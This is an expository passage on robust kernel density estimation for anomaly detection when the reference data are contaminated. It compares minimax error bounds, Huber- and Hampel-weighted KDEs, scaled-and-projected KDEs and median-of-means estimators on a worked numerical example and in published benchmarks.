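Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that more data can replace secrecy in a wide range of problems. The operator collects a much larger sample and runs the estimator on a random part of it. Seeing the whole sample helps an adversary little, because they can't tell which points the estimator will use. In the proof, the larger sample grows with the fourth power of the number of points the estimator needs, so an estimator that needs 1,000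 points would require roughly 10¹². A much smaller sample may be enough in practice, but for mean testing the required size can still grow from *n* to at least about *n*^(4/3), or from 1,000 to 10,000. Subsampling also leaves ε unchanged.

### Why the data cannot identify the inliers

Suppose that 1,000 readings form three groups: 900 around 0 and two tight clusters of 50, one around 6 and one around −6. Suppose we also know that exactly 5 per cent of the readings are outliers. The cluster at 6 could be a fault and the cluster at −6 a rare but normal operating state, or the reverse. Both explanations give the same mixture with the same ε, so collecting more readings would never show which is correct.

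Vandermeulen and Scott (2014), in *Robust Kernel Density Estimation by Scaling and Projection in Hilbert Space*, turn this into a short proof. Take any density *f*₀ and two different candidates for the outlier density, *g*₁ and *g*₂, with ε below one half, and define two inlier densities:

$$f_1=\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)f_0+\varepsilon g_1}{1-\varepsilon},\qquad f_2=\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)f_0+\varepsilon g_2}{1-\varepsilon}$$

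Then (1 − ε)*f*₁ + ε*g*₂ and (1 − ε)*f*₂ + ε*g*₁ are the same density, so no procedure can return *f*₁ in one case and *f*₂ in the other, even with unlimited data and a known ε. The proof requires only two candidates for *g*. So if the inlier density can be anything and the contamination's mean is unknown, no general method can remove the contamination, even when it is known to be normal with a known variance.

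The problem is harder when ε is unknown. In the original worked example, the 50 points at 6 could all be inliers from a rare operating state, and then ε is zero and the contaminated estimate is correct. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, note that nobody can estimate ε when *g* is unspecified. Every robust estimator therefore depends on an explicit or implicit assumption about the outliers.

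### What people assume instead

Almost every method assumes that outliers are a minority. This rules out treating the 950 points around 0 as the outliers, but it doesn't help with small groups. All the points at 6 are outliers, even though they make up only 5 per cent of the whole set.

A second common assumption is that outliers lie apart from the inliers, in low-density regions. An operator who relies on it might fit a density, discard the points with the lowest density and fit again. Vandermeulen and Scott show that this recovers the inlier density exactly only if the outliers lie outside the region of the inliers and the inlier density ends in a sharp drop instead of tailing off. The density of real measurements usually tails off, so discarding low-density points also removes inliers.

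They prefer to assume that contamination is diffuse. In their version, *g* is constant wherever inliers can occur and no higher anywhere else. Contamination then adds a flat layer beneath the inlier density, and anyone who knows ε can remove it by scaling the mixture up and slicing off the bottom:

$$\max\left\{\frac{p(x)}{1-\varepsilon}-\alpha,\;0\right\}$$

α is the constant that makes the result integrate to 1. Vandermeulen and Scott prove that this operation recovers *f* if and only if their assumption holds.

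The operation fails badly on the worked example, the exact mixture of 95 per cent standard normal inliers and a 5 per cent cluster at 6. It gives an α of about 0.008, which sets the inlier density to zero beyond about ±2.8 but leaves more than 90 per cent of the cluster in place. The cluster survives because its density is high, which the operation treats as a sign of normality.

Novelty detection, where the operator has a clean sample as well as a contaminated one, often relies on a weaker condition called irreducibility. It requires that the outlier distribution is not itself a mixture containing some of the inlier distribution. The need for it follows from a formula in *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020). If *P* is the inlier distribution and *Q* the outlier distribution, anyone can relabel a share δ of the inliers as outliers without changing the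 mixture:

$$(1-\varepsilon)P+\varepsilon Q=(1-\varepsilon-\delta)P+(\varepsilon+\delta)K,\qquad K=\frac{\varepsilon Q+\delta P}{\varepsilon+\delta}$$

Irreducibility rules out every *K* of this kind. 1 − ε then equals the minimum ratio of the mixture density to the inlier density (*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, 2023). In the worked example, the density estimate at 0 is 0.363 with the cluster and 0.382 without it. Their ratio is 0.95, which gives the correct ε of 5 per cent.

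The two distributions can overlap and still satisfy the condition. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two normal distributions with different means, which satisfy it if the inliers are at least as spread out as the outliers. The condition fails if the outliers are more spread out. For example, if the outliers have the same mean as the inliers and three times their standard deviation, the ratio never falls below 0.967, and a true ε of 5 per cent looks like 3.3 per cent. The missing outliers are distributed exactly like inliers, so overlooking them does not harm the density estimate.

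Irreducibility identifies ε only if clean data is also available, and how to estimate ε in practice depends on the model being fitted. Without clean data, the operator can only set an upper limit on ε, perhaps by checking a random sample of records by hand.

### The error that more data cannot remove

Even a correct upper limit on ε leaves an error that no estimator can avoid. Liu and Gao (2018), in *Density Estimation with Contaminated Data*, worked out its size for estimating a one-dimensional density at a single point. They put no restriction on the outliers and measured the squared error in the worst case, meaning the least favourable combination of inlier density and outliers. The smallest achievable worst-case error, called the minimax risk, is up to a constant factor the larger of two terms:

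$$\max\left\{\,n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+1}},\;\varepsilon^{\frac{2\beta}{\beta+1}}\right\}$$

β measures how smooth the inlier density is. At β = 1 the density's slope is bounded, and at β = 2 the slope can change only at a bounded rate. The first term is the usual error from a limited sample, and it shrinks as *n* grows. The second term doesn't depend on *n*.

A balance of areas explains the second term. Within a window of width *h*, a density of smoothness β can rise and fall by about *h*^β, so the largest bump that fits has an area of about *h* × *h*^β = *h*^(β+1). Outliers with a total mass of ε can imitate a bump of area ε. Setting the two areas equal gives

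$$h=\varepsilon^{\frac{1}{\beta+1}},\qquad \text{height}=h^{\beta}=\varepsilon^{\frac{\beta}{\beta+1}}$$

Nobody can tell whether a bump of this height belongs to the inliers or the outliers, so any estimator is wrong by at least half the height in one of the two cases. Squaring the height gives the second term.

The second term overtakes the first when *n* exceeds ε^(−(2β+1)/(β+1)). Ignoring constants, the figures are:

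| ε | Points after which more data stop helping, β = 1 | Remaining error in the density, β = 1 | Points after which more data stop helping, β = 2 | Remaining error in the density, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 | 0.32 | 46 | 0.22 |
| 5% | 90 | 0.22 | 150 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.10 | 2,200 | 0.046 |
| 0.1% | 32,000 | 0.032 | 100,000 | 0.010 |

An operator with 1,000 points and an ε of 5 per cent is well past the limit in either case. Collecting ten times as many points from the same source would not reduce the worst-case error, but cleaning the set to an ε of 1 per cent would more than halve it.

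An ordinary KDE already achieves this rate with the right bandwidth. Liu and Gao bound its squared error by the sum of three terms: 1/(*nh*) for sampling noise, *h*^(2β) for blurring and ε²/*h*² for contamination. The third term is largest when all the outliers are at the point of interest. It shrinks as *h* grows, so the best bandwidth is wider for contaminated data than for clean data. Because the ordinary KDE achieves this rate, no robust estimator can improve on its worst-case error by more than a constant factor, although one may do much better on accidental contamination, which tends to be milder.

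The contamination term doesn't depend on what the adversary knows, because replacing one point changes a KDE by at most the height of one bump divided by *n*. With *h* = 0.3, 50 points out of 1,000 can change the estimate at any one place by at most 0.067. The cluster in the worked example raises the estimate at 6 by 0.063, which is close to that maximum.

In *d* dimensions, the second term becomes ε^(2β/(β+d)), which is larger. For β = 1 and ε = 5 per cent, the remaining error rises from 0.22 in one dimension to 0.61 in five, even though a standard normal density in five dimensions peaks at only 0.010. Such a guarantee is useless for a detector with more than a few features unless the operator can rule out some kinds of outlier.

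Contamination causes much less error if outliers cannot form tight clusters. If the outlier density is also smooth, Liu and Gao find that contamination adds a squared error of at most about ε² in any number of dimensions, which gives an error of 0.05 instead of 0.22 in the one-dimensional case. The added error is even smaller where outliers are known to be sparse. In *Robust Density Estimation under Besov IPMs*, Uppal, Singh and Póczos (2020) obtained faster rates for the whole density by assuming only that the outlier density is bounded, and found that further smoothness did not improve those rates.

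### Why the error matters most to a detector

The remaining error is the same size whether the density is high or low, but the anomaly score depends on the logarithm of the density. Adding 0.05 to the estimate at the centre of the worked example changes the score from 0.96 to 0.84, which makes no practical difference. At the alarm threshold, where the density is 0.017, the same error changes the score from 4.06 to 2.70, and the alarm doesn't sound. At the point 6, it changes the score from 17.5 to 3.0.

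The detector still fails when the constants omitted from the table are included. The standard normal curve has a maximum slope of 0.242. A triangular cluster centred on 6 with sides of that slope and 5 per cent of the points has a peak density of 0.11. An operator who knows only that ε is at most 5 per cent and that the inlier density is no steeper than a standard normal curve can't tell whether the cluster is inliers or contamination, so the inlier density at 6 could be practically zero or 0.11. Any single estimate is therefore off by at least 0.055 in one of the two cases, which is three times the density at the threshold.

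The results look better when error is averaged over the whole density. Chen and colleagues measured error by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. They found that contamination adds only about ε to the error, and that an estimator can achieve this without knowing ε. Their estimator compares every pair in a large list of candidate densities, which Uppal and colleagues point out can't be computed in practice. The guarantee would also be weak for a detector. A false-alarm rate is a probability, so with an error of 5 percentage points in total variation, a detector designed for 1 per cent false alarms could produce 6 per cent.

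Uppal and colleagues connect the two kinds of result. In one dimension with β = 1 and ε = 5 per cent, their rates give an error of about 0.05 for the average absolute difference, 0.14 for the root-mean-square difference and 0.22 for the largest difference. The 0.22 equals Liu and Gao's figure for a single point, because a worst-case analysis of one point assumes that the outliers are at that point. It is probably the right figure to plan with, because a detector's error where it is weakest matters more than its average error, especially if an attacker is looking for the weakness.

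Liu and Neykov (2025), in *Robust density estimation over star-shaped density classes*, extend the theory beyond smooth densities. A class of densities is star-shaped if it has a central member that can be mixed with any other member, in any proportion, without leaving the class. Densities that only rise or only fall are an example. Liu and Neykov let an adversary corrupt a fixed share of the points, up to one third, and measure the squared difference between the estimate and the truth, integrated over a known bounded region. The minimax risk is, up to constants,

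$$\min\left\{\max\left(\tau^{*2},\,\varepsilon\right),\;d^{2}\right\}$$

In this formula, *d* is the greatest distance between two densities in the class, and τ*² is the error that would remain with clean data. That error depends on the sample size and on how varied the class is.

The upper bound holds in general, but the matching lower bound holds only if the class contains densities that are easy to confuse. Liu and Neykov's example compares a flat density on the interval from 0 to 1 with one that is half as high over the first ε/2 of the interval and one and a half times as high over the last ε/2. Their total variation distance and squared distance are both ε/4. Classes of smooth densities contain no such steps, and the squared error that contamination adds can be as low as ε² for them.

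### Why no method can adapt to everything

The best bandwidth depends on ε and β, and an operator seldom knows either. Liu and Gao show that not knowing one of them increases the error by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of *n*. They use Lepski's method, which computes the estimate at a series of bandwidths. If ε is known, the operator chooses the widest bandwidth whose estimate agrees with all the narrower ones, allowing for noise and contamination. If β is known, the operator chooses the narrowest bandwidth whose estimate agrees with all the wider ones, allowing for blurring.

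When ε and β are both unknown, the comparison no longer works. Suppose the estimate at 6 rises sharply as the bandwidth narrows. The cause could be a cluster of outliers added to a smooth inlier density, or a genuine spike in a rougher, uncontaminated one. Removing the spike is wrong in the second case, and keeping it is wrong in the first. The rougher the inlier density is allowed to be, the taller the spike can be. Liu and Gao use this to prove that no estimator can guarantee an error that shrinks at a rate set by the actual *n*, ε and β. If the outlier density is smooth, adapting to both unknowns again adds little error.

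A lower limit on smoothness is enough to guarantee that the estimate converges to the truth as *n* grows and ε shrinks, though possibly more slowly than if β were known. The operator can sometimes get such a limit from the physics of the measurement. If a sensor adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every reading, no group of genuine readings can have a standard deviation of 0.1, so a group that narrow must come from something else, such as a stuck sensor or planted points. The operator can't detect a fault that the sensor measured in the usual way like this, because its readings carry the same noise.

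### Scattered outliers move the threshold, clusters change the ranking

For a detector, the arrangement of the outliers matters more than these error rates suggest, because detection depends on ranking. Suppose the outlier density has the same value *u* everywhere in the region where inputs can fall. The mixture density is then

$$p(x)=(1-\varepsilon)f(x)+\varepsilon u$$

The mixture density rises whenever *f*(*x*) rises, so it ranks any two inputs exactly as the inlier density does. The AUROC depends only on this ranking, so it is the same for every ε below 1.

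The threshold does have to change. In the version of the worked example where the 50 outliers lie evenly between −10 and 10, an operator who knows the exact inlier density and wants a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent would flag inputs where that density falls below 0.0018. The mixture density never falls below 0.0025 between −10 and 10, so a detector using it with the same threshold would raise no alarms there. Resetting the threshold to 0.0042, using clean calibration data, restores the original detector exactly.

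A density fitted to a finite sample follows this rule only approximately. With 50 scattered outliers, about 1.5 lie within one bandwidth of any point, so the estimate can be higher at 5 or at 6 by chance. These errors are mostly harmless because both inputs are far beyond the threshold. Whether outliers count as evenly spread depends on how the input is recorded, as it does for anomalies.

A cluster reverses the ranking of two inputs *x* and *y*, where *y* is the more normal, if

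$$\varepsilon\,[g(x)-g(y)]>(1-\varepsilon)\,[f(y)-f(x)]$$

The right side is tiny when both inputs lie in the tails, so a few outliers are enough. In the worked example, about 15 clustered outliers in 1,000 points raise the estimate at 6 above the threshold for 1 per cent false alarms. Clean calibration data can't correct this, because any threshold high enough to catch inputs at 6 would also flag many inliers. Evenly scattered outliers would not hide an input at 6 at any ε, provided the sample is large and the operator resets the threshold.

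Scoring by density already assumes that anomalies are spread evenly, and Vandermeulen and Scott use this to support assuming that contamination is diffuse. Under that assumption, a robust density estimate adds little beyond a well-set threshold. Robust estimation is needed most when contamination is clustered, but methods that assume diffuse contamination are least reliable there.

An operator with limited time should therefore look for small, dense groups in the reference set before checking isolated points, even if those look stranger. Someone who knows the process then has to identify each group, because a rare operating state, a repeated fault and a recent drift in normal inputs can all produce similar clusters.

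## Down-weighting outlying points in a kernel density estimate

Checking groups of reference points by hand takes time and knowledge of the process, so an operator may prefer an estimator that automatically limits the effect of contamination. Kim and Scott keep the form of the KDE but give less weight to points that look outlying. They expect this to work if the outliers overlap little with the inliers, are diffuse rather than concentrated, and are a minority of the set.

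### The estimate as an average of functions

Each bump in a KDE is a function, and the KDE is the average of these functions. Kim and Scott treat the bumps as points in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions with lengths and angles. The inner product of two bumps in this space equals the height of one bump at the other's centre. Like any average, the KDE minimises the sum of squared distances to the points averaged. If Φ(Xᵢ) is the bump centred on Xᵢ, then

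$$\hat f_{\text{KDE}}=\arg\min_{g}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert \Phi(X_i)-g\rVert^{2}$$

Squaring gives distant points a large say in the result. Statisticians have long dealt with this problem for ordinary averages by replacing the square with a loss ρ that grows more slowly. Kim and Scott do the same for functions:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{g}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho\big(\lVert \Phi(X_i)-g\rVert\big)$$

They prove that the solution is a weighted KDE, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1. The weight of each point is proportional to φ(*dᵢ*), where *dᵢ* is the distance from its bump to the estimate and φ(*d*) is the slope of ρ at *d* divided by *d*. With the squared loss, φ is constant and the solution is the ordinary KDE. With a robust loss, φ falls as the distance grows.

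Expanding the squared distance shows which points lose weight:

$$d_i^{2}=\tau^{2}-2\hat f(X_i)+\lVert\hat f\rVert^{2}$$

Here τ² is the peak height of a bump. The first and last terms are the same for every point, so a point is far from the estimate exactly when the estimated density at that point is low. The method therefore uses only the estimated density at each point, so outliers packed tightly enough to have a high density keep their weight.

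### Huber's and Hampel's losses

Kim and Scott consider two standard losses. Hampel's loss has three cut-offs, *a* < *b* < *c*, and gives

$$\varphi(d)=\begin{cases}1 & d<a\\[2pt] a/d & a\le d<b\\[2pt] \dfrac{a\,(c-d)}{(c-b)\,d} & b\le d<c\\[2pt] 0 & d\ge c\end{cases}$$

Huber's loss has only the cut-off *a* and uses *a*/*d* for every larger distance, so no weight reaches zero.

In their experiments, Kim and Scott used Hampel's loss. They first computed a preliminary estimate with ρ(*d*) = *d*, then set *a*, *b* and *c* to the median, 75th and 85th percentiles of the distances from it. The least dense 15 per cent of the reference set therefore starts with zero weight, even if the set contains no outliers.

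### Computing the weights

The weights and the estimate depend on each other, so Kim and Scott alternate between updating them. Each round computes every point's distance from the current estimate, converts the distances to weights with φ, and rescales the weights to add up to 1. The rounds stop when the total loss changes by less than one part in 10⁸. The loss never rises between rounds. With Huber's loss, the rounds converge to the single best solution under mild conditions. Hampel's loss is not convex, so the result can depend on the starting point. Kim and Scott start from the preliminary estimate.

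Each round takes time proportional to *n*², and Kim and Scott typically needed well under 100 rounds. For 1,000 points, each round handles a million pairs, which is trivial. For 100,000 points, storing the kernel values for all pairs takes about 80 gigabytes. Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues (2020) point out in *Robust Kernel Density Estimation with Median-of-Means principle* that the ordinary KDE has no such fitting step, while scoring a new input takes the same amount of computation with either estimator.

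### The first round on the worked example

The worked example has 950 inliers around 0, 50 outliers around 6 and *h* = 0.3. Here τ² is 1.330 and the squared length of the ordinary KDE is 0.252, so the squared distance of a point is 1.582 minus twice its density. For simplicity, the round below starts from the ordinary KDE instead of the preliminary estimate; the order of the points is nearly the same under both. The cut-offs are then *a* = 1.004, *b* = 1.108 and *c* = 1.168.

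| Position of the reference point | Density | Distance | φ, Huber | φ, Hampel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.363 | 0.925 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.229 | 1.060 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.129 | 1.150 | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.058 | 1.211 | 0.83 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 1.253 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 6 (cluster) | 0.063 | 1.207 | 0.83 | 0 |

Huber's loss barely helps. The distances range only from 0.925 to 1.258, because the distance between two bumps that don't overlap is the same whether their centres are 3 or 300 units apart. The density estimate at 6 falls only from 0.063 to about 0.055, and the detector still passes inputs there.

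Hampel's loss removes the cluster completely. It also removes about 100 inliers, all those beyond ±1.62. With a clean reference set of the same size, it would remove 150 inliers, those beyond ±1.44. The anomaly scores change as follows:

| Input | Ordinary KDE, clean set | Ordinary KDE, with the cluster | Hampel weights, with the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 2.85 | 5.1 |
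| 3 | 5.09 | 5.14 | 17 |
| 6 | 17.5 | 2.76 | about 115 |

The ranking is correct again, but the density at 2 is now ten times too low. If the operator kept the old threshold of 4.06, the detector would flag everything beyond about ±1.84, including 6.6 per cent of inliers instead of 1 per cent. Resetting the threshold on clean calibration data fixes this completely, because the inliers have a single symmetrical peak and the new estimate still falls steadily on both sides of it.

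Later rounds down-weight more of the tails. The first round concentrates the estimate, which increases its distance from every tail point, but the cut-offs stay the same. The second round already gives zero weight to inliers beyond about ±1.3.

Down-weighting fails when the cluster of outliers is larger. If 200 of the 1,000 points are outliers, the density at 6 is 0.252, and the density at a typical outlier is higher than at about 40 per cent of the points. All the outliers keep nearly full weight, while the inliers in the sparsest regions lose theirs. The outliers' share of the total weight rises from 20 to about 25 per cent, so down-weighting makes the contamination worse. The effect changes gradually with the size of the cluster. In the first round, the whole cluster gets zero weight if it makes up no more than about 7 per cent of the set, and most of it keeps nearly full weight at 15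 per cent.

The bandwidth also matters, because narrower bumps make the estimate taller at a tight cluster. With *h* = 0.1, about half of the original 50 outliers get nonzero weight. Kim and Scott set the bandwidth to the median distance between a point and its nearest neighbour. In this one-dimensional example, that distance would be roughly 0.001, and the estimate would be a row of separate spikes. Their rule suits data with several dimensions, where neighbours are further apart.

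### What the influence function measures

Kim and Scott also measure robustness with an influence function, which gives the effect of adding a very small amount of probability at one point. If *F* is the distribution of the data, *T*(*x*; *F*) is the density estimated at *x*, and δ is a distribution with all its probability at *x′*, the influence of *x′* on the estimate at *x* is

$$IF(x,x')=\lim_{s\to0}\frac{T\big(x;(1-s)F+s\,\delta_{x'}\big)-T(x;F)}{s}$$

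For the ordinary KDE, this is the height at *x* of a bump centred on *x′*, minus the current estimate at *x*. For the robust KDE, the new bump is multiplied by

$$\alpha'=\frac{\varphi(d')}{\frac1n\sum_i\varphi(d_i)}$$

where *d′* is the distance from the new bump to the estimate. An isolated new point thus has less influence on the density around it than in an ordinary KDE if it is less dense than the average reference point. In a clean version of the worked example, a point added at 6 has an α′ of zero with Hampel's loss and about 0.82 with Huber's.

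In classical statistics, an estimator counts as robust if its influence function is bounded. Even the ordinary KDE meets this criterion, so Kim and Scott compared the size of the influence instead. They fitted the ordinary and robust KDEs to clean data from 15 datasets and added outliers one at a time. The robust KDE had a smaller median influence on all 15, both at the added point and over the whole density.

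This result concerns single points. One faulty reading does little harm even to the ordinary KDE, because one kernel in 1,000 adds little density. But two hundred clustered outliers change the estimate that determines their own weights, so a small influence for each added point gives no protection against them.

### Results on 15 datasets

Kim and Scott tested detection on 15 classification datasets, treating one class as inliers and mixing points from another into the fitting set. In the handwritten-digit data, for instance, zeros were inliers and ones were outliers, and they reduced the data from 784 dimensions to 8. They varied the number of outliers per inlier from 0 to 0.30, so outliers made up 0 to 23 per cent of the fitting set (ε).

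They compared the estimators with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the datasets by the size of the difference between two methods, then adds up the ranks of the datasets each method won. With 15 datasets, the two sums add up to 120.

| Outliers per inlier | ε | Rank sums for AUROC, robust : ordinary | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 26 : 94 | 0.06 |
| 0.05 | 4.8% | 46 : 74 | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 9.1% | 67 : 53 | 0.72 |
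| 0.15 | 13.0% | 90 : 30 | 0.09 |
| 0.20 | 16.7% | 95 : 25 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 20.0% | 96 : 24 | 0.04 |
| 0.30 | 23.1% | 99 : 21 | 0.03 |

The ordinary KDE tended to do better on clean data, and the robust one was significantly better only when ε reached about 17 per cent. At ε = 5 per cent, which is typical of benchmark datasets, the robust KDE had no advantage. The *p*-values above ε = 16 per cent are not very small for a table with seven tests, but the steady trend makes a chance result less likely. The rank sums don't show how large the gains were.

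The worked example suggests the opposite pattern, with down-weighting helping at 5 per cent contamination and hurting at 20. The results probably differ because the outliers in these datasets are whole classes of real objects, which spread out much more than a cluster with a standard deviation of 0.1. They stay sparse even when numerous, so they continue to lose weight. At low contamination, the benefit is too small to make up for the lost inliers.

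Kim and Scott also tested a KDE that widens the bumps of points in sparse regions instead of lowering their weight. Like the robust KDE, it beat the ordinary KDE significantly at ε = 17 per cent and above, and the AUROCs of the two never differed significantly. It sets its bandwidths in a single pass over the data. It estimated the density itself much less accurately than the other two, but an operator who needs only a ranking could reasonably try it first.

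Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015) tested the robust KDE independently in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*. They built 25,685 benchmarks from 19 datasets and tested how well each of eight detectors found the anomalies in the same contaminated set it was fitted to. The table compares the robust KDE with an angle-based detector and an isolation forest, which scores points by how few random cuts separate them from the rest. The figures are averages on a logarithmic scale, converted back to AUROC.

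| Benchmarks | Robust KDE | Isolation forest | Angle-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added irrelevant features | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| About three irrelevant features added per original one | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Strongly clustered anomalies | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Of the eight detectors Emmott and colleagues tested, the robust KDE had the highest average when all the features came from the original data, but not when they added noise features or looked only at clustered anomalies. They left out benchmarks on which no detector clearly beat chance, so these averages are somewhat inflated. They also did not test an ordinary KDE, so it is unclear how much of the robust KDE's good performance came from down-weighting.

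### Scaling the estimate and projecting it back

Vandermeulen and Scott designed their scaled-and-projected KDE to approximate the scale-and-slice operation described earlier, which removes contamination that is uniform wherever inliers can occur. Applying that operation directly to a KDE requires integrating over the whole input space to find how much to slice off, which is impractical in many dimensions. They instead multiply the ordinary KDE by a factor β and look for the closest weighted KDE:

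$$\min_{w}\;\Big\lVert\,\beta\hat f_{\text{KDE}}-\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\,k(\cdot,X_i)\Big\rVert^{2}\quad\text{with } w_i\ge0,\ \sum_i w_i=1$$

Here, *k*(·, Xᵢ) is the bump centred on Xᵢ, and the distance is the squared difference integrated over the space. The scaled KDE has a total probability of β, so the weighted KDE must fall short of it somewhere. Squaring penalises one large shortfall more than several small ones, so the best solution spreads the shortfall evenly, which moves all the weight from sparse regions to dense ones. The problem is convex and has a single best density, so the starting point doesn't matter, but solving it takes repeated steps of about *n*² operations each.

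Vandermeulen and Scott prove that the estimate converges to the inlier density if the contamination is uniform in this sense and β equals 1/(1 − ε). The robust KDE has no such guarantee. In *Consistency of Robust Kernel Density Estimators*, Vandermeulen and Scott (2013) proved that, for a class of losses, the robust KDE converges to the density of all the data, including the contamination. As the bandwidth shrinks, τ² becomes much larger than the differences in density, so with Huber's loss and a cut-off tied to the typical distance, all the weights become nearly equal. Cut-offs set at percentiles avoid this, but they keep removing part of the inlier distribution however much data the operator collects.

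The guarantee for the scaled-and-projected KDE has limited value for a detector, because uniform contamination does not change the ranking of inputs. In the paper's published NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer observed that the target density is just the observed density shifted by a constant, and Vandermeulen and Scott agreed.

The guarantee also requires knowing ε. After a few preliminary trials, Vandermeulen and Scott used β = 2 in all their experiments with real data, which by their formula corresponds to an ε of 50 per cent. In the worked example, slicing with the correct β for an ε of 5 per cent left most of the cluster in place. Slicing with β = 2 removes the cluster, along with all inliers beyond about ±1.65. If the cluster makes up 20 per cent of the set, it keeps about 18 per cent of the total probability even with β = 2.

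Vandermeulen and Scott compared the methods on 12 datasets, with ε from 0 to 30 per cent, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an asymmetric measure of the difference between two densities. One direction of the divergence heavily penalises an estimate that places probability where there are no inliers. In that direction, the scaled-and-projected KDE beat the ordinary one at every ε, including zero, with *p*-values of 0.005 or less. The robust KDE tended to do better still, but the difference was significant only at ε = 15 per cent.

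The other direction penalises an estimate that is too low where inliers do occur, so it measures the damage to the tails. Here the scaled-and-projected KDE beat the robust one, with *p*-values of 0.052 up to ε = 10 per cent and between 0.02 and 0.04 above that. Its advantage over the ordinary KDE was not significant at any ε. They also tried discarding the 10 per cent of points with the lowest estimated density and refitting, but this did worse than their method in almost every test. They did not measure AUROC, so these results provide little evidence about which estimator makes the best detector.

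### Later kernel methods

Some later work applies the same weights elsewhere. *RKUM* (2025), a software package, extends Kim and Scott's reweighting algorithm to measures of covariance and correlation. In *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation* (2022), Han, Nguyen and colleagues used both kinds of weighting inside transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. They found that choosing a robust loss may require knowing what the outliers look like, and that the repeated rounds add computation and may not reach the best solution. They also tried taking the median of estimates from blocks of the data, which needs no learned weights.

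Hyndman, Kandanaarachchi and Turner (2026), in *When lookout sees crackle*, leave the weights equal and score each reference point by its density under an estimate built from the other points, with lower densities scoring higher. They then fit a distribution to the highest scores and flag points that are improbable under it. Removing a point's own kernel helps detect an isolated outlier, but in the worked example it lowers the density at 6 only from 0.063 to 0.062, because the other 49 outliers remain.

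*Wasserstein Filtering* (Xu, Chen and Huang, 2026) addresses clusters more directly by choosing all the points to discard together. It looks for the subset whose removal most changes the distribution, as measured by the Wasserstein distance. This is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. In the worked example, removing the 50 outliers gives a distance of 0.30, while removing the 50 lowest readings gives only 0.12. The outliers stand out because they are far from the rest of the data, regardless of their density, so a 20 per cent cluster would stand out too.

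Xu and colleagues also tried scoring points one at a time. This worked for isolated outliers but missed the group structure of clustered ones. The joint method needs a value for ε, although they give a way to choose it from the data. The method would also discard a rare operating state at 6 as readily as a fault. Their guarantee assumes that outliers are either well separated from the inliers or practically indistinguishable from them, so it does not cover a cluster just outside the normal range.

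### When the lost tails are worth it

How much down-weighting harms detection depends on the shape of the inlier distribution. In the worked example, trimming both tails of a symmetrical distribution did not change the ranking. But suppose inlier readings follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so they are never negative but have a long upper tail, and a faulty sensor returns −1. With *h* = 0.3 and a large clean reference set, an ordinary KDE can flag this reading at a false-alarm rate of about 0.04 per cent. The first round with Hampel's loss removes all reference points above 1.9, so ordinary high readings score as more anomalous than −1. Flagging −1 then requires a false-alarm rate of about 8 per cent, and changing the threshold can't fix this because the ranking itself is wrong.

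Rare operating states cause a similar problem. The earlier set has 900 readings around 0 and two clusters of 50, one from a legitimate state at −6 and one from a fault at 6. In the first round, Hampel's loss gives zero weight to nearly all the readings in both clusters. Readings at −6 then score above 100, although they make up 5 per cent of the inliers. To keep false alarms at 1 per cent, the operator must raise the threshold until most readings at −6 pass, and at that threshold an input at 4 also passes. The ordinary KDE misses the fault at 6 but flags an input at 4.

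Down-weighting is therefore most likely to help when the operator suspects heavy but scattered contamination, perhaps 15 per cent or more, and knows that the process has neither rare normal states nor a long tail on one side. It also needs clean calibration data for resetting the threshold. At lower contamination, the ordinary KDE is the better default, and the weights are more useful for choosing which points to inspect. In the worked example, Hampel's loss flags 150 of the 1,000 points as suspect, 50 of which lie close together around 6. Someone who knows the process can decide whether that group is a fault, delete it if so, and refit an ordinary KDE with the inlier tails intact.

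## Taking the median over blocks of the reference set

Down-weighting sets each reference point's weight from the estimated density around it, so a large cluster of outliers can keep its weight. The median-of-means KDE of Humbert and colleagues instead splits the reference set into blocks, so that each outlier can affect only one block, and takes the median of the blocks' density estimates. Its guarantee depends on how many outliers there are, not on where they lie.

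### How the estimator works

The operator splits the *n* reference points at random into *S* blocks of equal size and fits an ordinary KDE to each block. The estimate at any input *x* is the median of the block estimates there:

$$\hat f_{\text{MoM}}(x)\;\propto\;\operatorname{median}\big(\hat f_1(x),\dots,\hat f_S(x)\big)$$

The median comes from different blocks at different inputs, so the result may not integrate to 1. Humbert and colleagues divide it by its integral where they need a proper density. A detector can skip this step because dividing by a constant doesn't change the ranking of inputs. With *S* = 1, the method is the ordinary KDE. Unlike the robust KDE, the method has no weights to fit, and scoring an input takes about as long as with an ordinary KDE.

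Humbert and colleagues give a small example in which the median removes the error completely. The inliers are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, the outliers are drawn uniformly between −3 and 3, and each bump is flat and extends *h* to either side. The true density at 2 is zero. The ordinary KDE is also zero there only if no outlier falls within *h* of 2, which has a probability of about 0.5 per cent with 50 outliers and *h* = 0.3. If more than half the blocks contain no outliers, the median at 2 is exactly zero.

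### The guarantee and its proof

The main theorem requires *S* to be at least 2ε*n* + 1, one more than twice the number of outliers. In the version that Humbert and colleagues published in 2022, the error at every *x* is then, with probability at least 1 − e^(−γ), at most

$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{S\,\big(\log S+\gamma+\log(1/h)\big)}{n\,h^{d}}}+C_2\,h^{\beta}$$

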